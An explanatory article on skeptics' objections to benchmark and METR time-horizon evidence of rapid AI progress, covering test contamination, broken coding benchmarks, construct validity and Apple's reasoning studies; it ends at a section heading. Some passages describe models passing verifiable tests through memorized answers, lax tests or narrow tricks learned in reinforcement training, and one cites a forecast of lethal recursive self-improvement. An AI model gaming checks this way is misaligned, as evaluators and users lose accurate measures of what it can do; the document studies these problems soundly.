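# Skeptic objections to benchmark and time-horizon evidence of rapid AI progress

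## The evidence and what skeptics dispute

Most of the public evidence that artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing fast comes from tests in which researchers score AI models on a set of problems and compare new models with old ones. Scores have risen steeply for several years, and many people in the industry, in finance and in AI safety infer that AI systems will soon do long stretches of skilled work on their own. Skeptics reject part or all of this inference, and they disagree about where it goes wrong.

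A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The history of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a 2020 benchmark with questions on subjects including history, law and genetics, is typical. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the best model scored 43.9% when the test appeared, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores, because errors in some questions meant that no model could legitimately score much above 93%. MMLU had reached saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Researchers respond to saturation by writing a harder test, but there is no obvious way to convert scores on the old test to scores on the new one, so a series of benchmarks does not by itself give a rate of progress.

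Two more terms recur in the dispute. A verifiable task is one whose success a person or a program can check quickly and clearly. For example, a program can test whether code works, but not whether a lawyer chose the right strategy. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and memory during a test and sets its number of attempts. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model, so every score reflects both the model and the harness.

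In 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, proposed measuring AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers hired programmers, recorded how long they took on a wide range of software tasks, and gave AI models the same tasks. They used the results to estimate each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, at which the model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though models usually finish much sooner than the person would.

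The measure spread because it put models from 2019 and 2026 on one scale, in units that anyone understands. It also suited AI agents (systems that work through many steps with little supervision), which exam-style tests measured poorly. According to a New York Times feature that The Indian Express republished in 2026, investors and AI researchers now study METR's chart obsessively.

GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about four minutes. By May 2026 the chart had reached about sixteen hours with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged readers to take that result calmly in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. The horizon of the best models doubled roughly every seven months in METR's original data and every three to four months more recently. In November 2026, after a review inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was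 improving its models at close to twice its earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times.

### The inference in six premises

Nobody can read "AI will soon work alone for days" directly off these numbers. The conclusion needs six premises:

1. Scores rise because ability rises, and not because the questions or answers leaked into the models' training data.
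2. The ability is general, so that a model which does well on tests of coding or mathematics has a skill that reaches beyond them.
3. Researchers and companies choose the tests fairly and report the scores fairly, without picking tasks, harnesses or results that flatter a model.
4. METR's method measures time horizons soundly, including the human working times on which they rest.
5. Success on test tasks carries over to autonomous work, meaning work that a system completes to a usable standard without human intervention.
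6. The trend will continue.

These premises can fail separately, with different consequences. Widespread leakage would cast doubt on the rise in ability itself. If only the step from tests to autonomous work fails, ability has still risen, but the conclusion about autonomy does not follow. An error that inflates every time horizon by the same factor would change today's figure but not the rate of growth.

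### Who disputes what

In a critique that circulated widely in January 2026 and later appeared in edited form as *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argued that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from METR's chart. He argued that many of METR's tasks have solutions on the public internet, which may have leaked to the models, and that the tasks are too tidy to resemble real software engineering. He also argued that METR took its human working times from too few people, most of them from its own staff's professional network, and rewarded slowness by paying them by the hour.

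Marcus accepts for the sake of argument that METR made the graph carefully, but he disputes that it shows general ability and that the trend can be extrapolated. The tasks come from software development, where programs can verify the answers, and he suspects that much of the recent gain comes from code interpreters, checking tools and harnesses, more than from larger models. He compares extrapolating the trend to assuming that a baby that doubles its weight in four months will keep doubling it until college, which he calls the "trillion pound baby fallacy". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also rejects the step to general ability, because he thinks large language models are the wrong kind of system to reach human-level intelligence.

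The technology writer Ramez Naam questions whether benchmark results carry over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), he grants that the charts may be "narrowly correct" about benchmarks, but objects that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI succeeding only at far shorter tasks than the charts imply. He blames the scoring method more than the people who use it, because tests that a machine must mark as success or failure favor clear-cut problems and leave out the messiness of real work.

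The fullest account of why that gap exists is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. It separates capability, reliability and adoption. Capability is what an AI method can do in tests. Reliability is how often it succeeds at a given kind of task. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the technology, and it spreads only as people change their habits, organizations restructure and legislatures sometimes change the law.

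Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are an imperfect measure of capability in professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the bar exam. The exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, while much of a lawyer's most valuable work is drafting and judgment with no single right answer. They argue that the easier a task is to score, the less likely it is to resemble the work that defines a profession. The exam has weak construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

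Self-driving cars illustrate the gap between capability and reliability. They took more than two decades to develop because errors on the road have serious consequences, so each round of learning had to proceed cautiously. Adoption can lag even further behind. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Factory owners saw little productivity benefit from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until they redesigned their buildings around it.

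So no single chart can track the whole process. In a slide presentation with the same title as the essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan matched benchmarks to methods, uplift studies (which measure how much AI changes a worker's speed or output) to products, surveys to early adoption, and economic indicators to the later adaptation of firms and institutions. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reported that in 2026 both men also joined a proposal that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy.

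These critics hold different views. Marcus expects current methods to hit limits. Narayanan and Kapoor say their forecast of slow change would hold even if capabilities improved rapidly, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they told readers not to mistake them for AI skeptics. Witkin thinks the METR graph cannot be fixed, whereas Naam praises many of the forecasts built around such measures and wants to replace them now only because better data exist. The critics also disagree about which measures to trust. Marcus cites the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, as a sign that Mythos was not far off trend, while Witkin considers most other benchmarks worse than METR's.

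Evaluators make several of the same criticisms themselves. In January, a main contributor to the time-horizon paper, writing for METR (2026), warned that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently, and that a 50% horizon does not mean people can hand over every shorter task. He added that any task a program can grade can also be used to train AI, so it is very hard to build a gradable test that does not overestimate real-world performance, a problem the critics mostly miss. Two months later, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) acknowledged that the results were growing more sensitive to analysts' choices as the task suite saturated.

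In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities kept growing exponentially while performance on work that needs judgment lagged. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Kapoor welcomed the move toward such open-ended tasks. The evaluators and their critics now agree on many of the faults but disagree about how much can still be learned from the charts.

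### Why the dispute matters

Some critics hold that warnings of catastrophe and commercial hype rest on the same inflated reading of the charts. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that utopian and dystopian forecasts both treat AI as something close to a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Marcus finds the same fallacy in a projection that Anthropic will earn $2 trillion in 2030 and in the alarm over METR's graph. Companies, for example, have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips in the hope of keeping the curve rising, according to a feature in The Indian Express. After METR's November report on Anthropic, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems)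 less than a year away, and that such rapid change would likely kill everyone. If success on tidy tasks does not carry over to autonomous work, investors and alarmed observers have made the same mistake. However, METR's report also drew on staff interviews, computing records and unreleased models, so criticizing the public chart is not enough to answer it. METR conceded that the index behind its estimate covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

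### The case that the charts are informative

Defenders of the charts mostly accept that they have faults but argue that they are still informative. The METR author who listed the limitations argues that the rate of growth matters more than any one model's figure. Because the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, he argues, moderate errors in the human completion times should barely change the estimated doubling time. Witkin replies that the errors need not be uniform. If specialists would finish the long tasks much faster than METR's recruits did, the true curve would be shallower. The METR author partly concedes a related point, that most of the longest tasks have only estimated human times, which could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

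Defenders also cite agreement between measures. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in October 2025 that scores on expert-level questions, research mathematics and graduate science had all risen within a year, along with time horizons. They admitted that developers sometimes optimize for benchmarks in ways that do not generalize, and that success on simulated customer service remained below 40%. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, found that progress on the ECI had also become about twice as fast in early 2024. Such agreement is good evidence that a flaw in one test did not create the whole rise, but it is weaker evidence of general ability, because most benchmarks consist of verifiable tasks, which developers train on hardest.

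In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher reported that her January 2026 forecasts for software engineering that year already looked much too conservative a month later. This is evidence against predictions that the scores would stall, but it doesn't show that the scores measure the right thing. A reader who replied to Witkin's article argued that the graph provides some evidence and so warrants some response, and that critics would help most by predicting exactly where the trend will fail to generalize. This is probably the most defensible conclusion.

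### Three different claims

Much of the public argument runs together three claims that need different evidence.

None of the critics above argues that AI is not improving. Marcus calls Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code a real advance, and Naam finds AI's performance in real work impressive. Witkin comes closest, but he argues only that METR's chart cannot establish progress, which leaves open what AI can do. To show that AI has stagnated, a critic would need evidence of flat scores on questions that the models could not have seen in training.

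A more common claim, and Marcus's main position, is that AI is improving more narrowly than the charts suggest. METR's own work gives this some support. It found that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. Results from other kinds of work are much more relevant to this claim than another record in coding.

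The remaining claim is that AI is improving but cannot yet be trusted to work alone. A system could be capable of every kind of office task and still fail one time in five, so the range of tasks it can do does not settle this claim. Whether that failure rate is tolerable depends on how much harm the failures do and how easily someone can catch them. Researchers can test the claim by measuring success rates on real work and how much human correction those rates depend on. An agent's mistake on the job supports this claim, but not the claim that AI has stopped improving.

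## Whether models had seen the answers

The first premise, that scores rise because ability rises, fails if the models had already seen the test. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers, or close copies, in a model's training data. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of internet text, and most benchmarks are online, so some contamination is hard to avoid. Whether the premise holds depends on how much of the rise in scores contamination explains.

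### Forms of contamination and ways to detect them

In the simplest case, the training data contains a verbatim copy of the test. Someone posts the questions with their answers, a crawler collects the page, and the model learns which answer follows which question. It can then answer correctly without solving the problem. Developers commonly guard against this by deleting training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark. That filter misses paraphrases and translations of the questions and answers, which may still let a model recognize the problem. A stricter filter deletes any text that is close in meaning to the test.

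A solution can also be public before anyone writes the test. Many coding benchmarks use bugs that open-source programmers have already fixed, and the fixes, discussions and release notes are online. A model can learn the answer from these even if its developer removes every copy of the benchmark from the training data. Witkin's complaint about public solutions to METR's tasks is an example.

Training data written to resemble the test is the hardest form of contamination to judge. A developer might generate thousands of problems in a benchmark's style without copying any question. The model then gets better at problems in that style, perhaps more than at the wider skill. There is no clear line between this and ordinary teaching, since a student who works through past exam papers also learns some of the subject.

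Researchers have several ways to look for contamination:

- They can write a fresh test that matches the old one in style and difficulty. If a model does worse on the new questions, the gap estimates how much familiarity with the old ones was worth. The method tends to miss training data in the style of the test, because that practice helps with the new questions as well.
- They can compare scores on problems from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. A drop after the cutoff suggests contamination, unless the later problems are simply harder.
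- They can prompt a model to recite the test. If it reproduces a long and unusual passage, it has almost certainly seen that passage. If it can't, that proves little, because a model may benefit from text that it cannot recite.
- They can measure how probable the model finds the exact wording of the test, or check whether it does better on the original wording than on a reworded version.

### The GSM1k study

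In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and runs evaluations, used the first of these methods on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI had released in 2021. Their paper, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), describes a new test of 1,205 problems, GSM1k, which they initially kept private. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps, without using a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem whose two answers differed.

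The result depends on the two tests being equally hard, so the researchers checked this in three ways. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one new problem from sets of five and were right 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones, which suggests that the new test was, if anything, slightly easier. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K also scored about the same on both tests.

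Many newer models scored lower on the new test than on the original benchmark. Zhang and colleagues reported drops of up to 13% in the version of the study that Scale AI summarized in May 2024, and up to 8% in the later version. Almost every release and size of the Phi and Mistral models scored lower, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also scored substantially lower. Scores for the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models barely dropped, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new questions.

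Even the models whose scores dropped could do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems, so its GSM8K score had overstated its ability. But it still solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama2-70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

To find out whether memorization caused the drops, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K and compared this with the size of its drop. The two were related. The first version of the paper reports an r² of 0.32, which means that differences in the models' ranks on one measure account for about a third of the differences in their ranks on the other. The later version's abstract gives an r² of 0.36, but its analysis gives 0.36 as the correlation itself, which would make r² about 0.13. On either reading, most of the variation has some other source.

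Results for individual models support the same conclusion. Math-Shepherd, a model based on Mistral, had one of the largest drops, although it did not find the GSM8K text especially probable. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training method leaked correct chains of reasoning for GSM8K questions without the questions themselves. The Llemma models, by contrast, had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but showed almost no drop. The researchers suggest that developers may also have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chosen the final version of a model by its benchmark score.

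The researchers offer two explanations for the small drops among the leading models. The models' developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough at arithmetic that having seen the answers no longer mattered. They favor the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one of its models. If the researchers are right, the result doesn't carry over to harder tests, where a model that can solve only half the problems could gain a great deal from a leak.

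### How much of a gain survives

Suppose a new model scores 90% on a public test and 82% on a new, matched test, while an older model scores 60% on both.

| | Public test | Matched new test |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 60% |
| New model | 90% | 82% |
| Gain | 30 points | 22 points |

The apparent gain is 30 points, of which 22, or about 73%, remain on the new test. The other 8 points are the best estimate of how much familiarity with the public test raised the newer model's score. The older model scored the same on both tests, which suggests that the new test isn't simply harder. If the older model had also dropped by 8 points, and nobody had reason to think it contaminated, the obvious explanation would be a harder test, and the gain would still be the full 30 points.

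Whether the 8-point drop could be due to chance depends on the number of questions. If each test has 1,000 independent questions, the drop has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance. With 100 questions each, the standard error is about 5 points, and the drop could easily be chance.

Contamination also distorts a trend only if it changes over time. If it had also added 8 points to the older model's public test score, that score would have been 68%, and the public gain would have been 22 points, the same as the true gain. Contamination could explain away a steep rise only if it kept getting worse, by nearly as much as the scores rose. A 13-point drop, the largest in either version of the GSM1k study, would still leave 17 points of the 30-point gain in this example.

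### Leaked answers and broken tests in coding

The reassuring result for the leading models in 2024 did not hold for the most widely reported coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code as it stood before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark for faults. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

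One reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out anything they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced the substance of one fix after seeing a short piece of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task and its fix, including the exact new pattern for checking usernames, from only the task's ID number. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

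These examples prove that all three models had seen some of the tasks or fixes. OpenAI wrote that models which had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but the examples don't show how much this raised total scores, and OpenAI gave no estimate. Its published evidence therefore doesn't fully support its conclusion that rising scores no longer reflect meaningful improvement in software development.

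The other reason was that many of the hidden tests rejected correct work. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

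The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because models often failed them. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If no model could honestly pass those 82, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The slowdown before the audit, when top scores rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, is therefore poor evidence that coding ability was leveling off.

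Leaked answers raise a score and faulty tests lower it, so the total alone doesn't show whether it is too high or too low. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that a later version of the software had added this parameter. If the model solved all 31 from memory, that raised its score by about 6 points. If those 31 are among the 82 faulty tasks, the other 51 may have lowered the score of a model that wrote correct fixes by up to 10 points.

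OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. OpenAI's prompts drew much less memorized material from models on its tasks, and no model recited a complete fix. Over eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, identified 200 broken tasks, and software engineers identified 249 in a separate review.

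Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict or descriptions that left out requirements, as in the older benchmark. Others had tests that were too lax, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, but by the lower count only 531 were sound. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, through lax tests, lucky guesses about unstated requirements or memory.

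Yet broken tasks cannot account for the whole rise. The score climbed by 57 points, and even by the engineers' higher count, broken tasks make up only 34% of the benchmark, so at least 23 points must have come from sound tasks. Leaks and better harnesses could still have contributed to those points. These audits give good reason to ignore a lead of a few points between two models, but much less reason to dismiss a rise this large.

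### Problems that nobody had solved

A stronger reply to the charge of memorization, defenders of the evidence argue, is that some of the problems AI has solved had no known answer, so there was no existing proof for a model to copy.

The reply works only if the problem was open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that he had missed. The literature search was useful, but it wasn't evidence that the model could produce a new proof.

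Later claims were better founded but still hard to interpret. When GPT-5.2 Pro helped solve another Erdős problem, the mathematician Terence Tao called it perhaps the clearest such case so far. He acknowledged that earlier proofs might have influenced the answer, but said the new proof was "rather different". The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* also describes a database of attempts on Erdős problems, in which AI succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time, mostly on easier ones.

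Tao has since described contamination in mathematics as a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from its training data. Toward the other end, it combines known results in a new way, as human mathematicians do in much legitimate research. He also complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out how many attempts they made, what the attempts cost and how much people helped. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, set out to fix these faults with a benchmark of only open problems.

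The benchmark, which Epoch AI released on 1 September 2026, has 68 problems. Bloom picked the ones he thought most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open on his site. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so no answer key is needed. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time, and no internet access or human help.

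In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 problems (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra disproved a conjecture about infinite graphs for $218 and proved a statement about prime factors for $247. It also disproved a conjecture that Erdős first posed in 1931, but Epoch did not count this result because the attempt cost $405.

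Epoch then made many more attempts with larger budgets and different setups. Astra solved five problems at least once, including the three above, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Another 172 attempts at other problems in the set all failed. By contrast, Astra disproved the graph conjecture in all six attempts. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments, which would be strange if the model were reproducing an argument from its training data.

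The results are evidence against the claim that models can only repeat solutions they have seen. They do not show that any older score was free of contamination, and Bloom warns that some of these problems may be solvable with a small change to a known method. The 3% may also understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long.

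Open problems can also be solved, and later models may then train on the solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, including the five from Epoch's own attempts. Every model Epoch had tested by then had a training cutoff before the first of these solutions appeared. For later models, Epoch can leave out any problem solved before the model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

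Another way to avoid leaks is to use problems whose solutions exist but have never been published. The First Proof project collects these from mathematicians who solved them in their own research. In its third round, in October 2026, thirty experts graded answers to ten problems without knowing which system had written them. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly, and that ProofCouncil, a harness built on Astra, answered nine. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 answered none. These problems had solutions of at most 12 pages, so they were probably much easier than Bloom's selection, which may explain why the same model scored 70% on this test and 3% on Bloom's. Ten problems are too few for a precise success rate, but memorization is unlikely to explain seven correct proofs.

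### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Many of the newly solved problems on Epoch's list come from a much larger release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 and grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If most of these results are correct and new, they are far stronger evidence against memorization than Epoch's handful of solutions.

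Much of that remains unconfirmed. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Some of the rest may be hard to check. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) said that a senior colleague had found the paper on one of his favorite problems unintelligible.

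A Lean proof shows that the argument is valid, provided that the formal statement matches the original problem. It does not show whether someone had already published the result, which was the mistake in October 2025, or whether the solution drew on unpublished work. After OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem in September, two mathematicians who had been working on it alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

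It is also hard to calculate a success rate from the number of successes. OpenAI disclosed how many problems it posed, which companies had not usually done, but it published only the results it considered significant, and one family may cover several problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that OpenAI did not release its prompts and that the independent advisory group it consulted had not endorsed the findings. For now, the results with Lean proofs of problems on Epoch's list deserve the most confidence, because Bloom had selected those problems as open and Epoch had fixed their formal statements before OpenAI published its answers.

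## Whether a high score shows general ability

Skeptics argue that a high score may not show general ability, because practice on one kind of question raises a model's scores on that kind without giving it the wider ability the questions are meant to test. Similarly, a learner who works through hundreds of sample questions for a driving theory test will probably pass, but may not drive any better. This objection, which can be called narrow test-taking, differs from contamination (leaked answers) because it could hold even if every question on the test were new to the model.

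The strong version of this objection is that none of the improvement on benchmarks carries over to other problems. Marcus makes the more moderate claim that some of it does, but less than the charts suggest. A few successes on unfamiliar problems are enough to refute the strong version. Testing the moderate version requires comparing how much a model improves on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of problems.

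### How practice can raise a score

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. The model can learn habits that help almost anywhere, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working, but it can also learn tricks that work only on one type of problem. Training rewards both equally, because the program checks only the answer. Most benchmarks also consist of verifiable tasks, so the same tricks can raise a model's scores on them.

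In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, describes an extensive form of such practice. A developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles like those in a benchmark, keeps the solutions that a program confirms, trains the model on the reasoning behind them, and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, the model has practiced on puzzles similar to almost any the test could contain. Keeping the test questions secret offers little protection if they closely resemble the public examples.

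### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did, because they also measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They call the thing they want to measure a construct, which is where the term construct validity comes from. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to AI benchmarks. Looking relevant, which psychologists call face validity, is weak evidence. Researchers can also look for:

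- Content validity: the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability. A driving test with no night driving would fall short here.
- Convergent validity: scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability.
- Discriminant validity: scores agree less well with tests of different abilities. If a "reasoning" test tracks vocabulary just as closely as it tracks other reasoning tests, it may not be measuring reasoning.
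- Criterion validity: scores predict success at something outside the test, such as a job.

AI benchmarks have a poor record of predicting performance outside the test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test but were useless for most tasks. Chess, which some researchers once considered a good proxy for general intelligence, is an older example. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that a time-horizon analysis based on chess would have put the computers of the early 1990s at hours or days of skilled work.

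### Arithmetic with the details changed

Two papers from Apple tested whether models that did well on reasoning benchmarks could really reason. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark that Scale AI's researchers had imitated for GSM1k. They turned each question into a template whose names and numbers could be changed, and generated 50 versions from each template. All versions of a question need the same steps, so a model that understands the problem should do about equally well on all of them.

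Harder versions of the questions added conditions, such as a per-minute phone charge that drops twice before a discount applies. A final set added a detail that looks relevant but isn't. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185 instead of 190.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models.

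| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two conditions added | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-27b | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning formally. Their weakest evidence is that scores dropped when the names and numbers in the questions were changed. Most models did better on the original questions, but a score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points. All the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be slightly easy, most models would show a drop. Ivanova and colleagues objected that the significance test used by Mirzadeh's team was unsuitable for comparing two sets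 of questions. Mirzadeh's team disagrees, but concedes that its results would not be statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

The irrelevant details had a far larger effect. Practice on school problems would teach a model to use every number in the question, since those problems rarely contain useless information. The kiwi question is clear, but some of the others are ambiguous. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful person might also wonder whether to subtract the donations.

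The researchers also tested narrow practice by training Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one added condition. The model got slightly better at such questions and worse at questions with two added conditions. They took this as a sign that more training data would not improve reasoning, but one small model is weak evidence for that conclusion. The strongest models in the same study were already much less fragile. With the added conditions, Phi-3.5-mini's score fell by 37 points, while o1-preview's did not fall.

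### Puzzles of rising difficulty

Apple's next paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), used puzzles that the researchers could make harder one step at a time. It compared reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, with versions of the same models that answer directly. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. In the other puzzles, the models had to swap rows of checkers, ferry pairs of people across a river and rearrange stacks of blocks.

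The direct versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better on easy puzzles, but worse on puzzles of medium difficulty. Past a certain difficulty, both scored zero. As the puzzles neared that difficulty, the reasoning versions wrote less before answering, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalize.

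Critics replied that some of the failures came from the experiment's design. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgments credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that the test had failed to separate the ability to reason from the ability to write out a long answer. The researchers allowed at most 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per answer. If writing down a move takes ten tokens, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, but the solution for 13 takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. Some of the river puzzles were also impossible, because a boat that holds three can't get six or more pairs across under the rules. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticizes the study for including unsolvable puzzles.

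These objections don't explain every failure, because models also failed on solvable puzzles while well below the token limit. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* suggests the models had some awareness of their limits, but such awareness is hard to tell apart from giving up.

Small slips probably explain more of the collapse. A model that knows the method and gets 99.9% of its moves right would complete the 10-disk puzzle without an error about 36% of the time, and the 13-disk puzzle about 0.03% of the time. Slips would also explain why the models did little better when Shojaee and colleagues gave them the algorithm. The collapse is good evidence that the models of early 2025 could not carry out very long procedures by hand, but weak evidence that they didn't understand those procedures.

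Models in 2026 do much better on comparable puzzles. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. But a single success that someone chose to publish doesn't give a success rate, and the game is a sequel. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are better evidence because their makers designed them so that practice wouldn't help.

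### ARC-AGI-2 and the limits of secrecy

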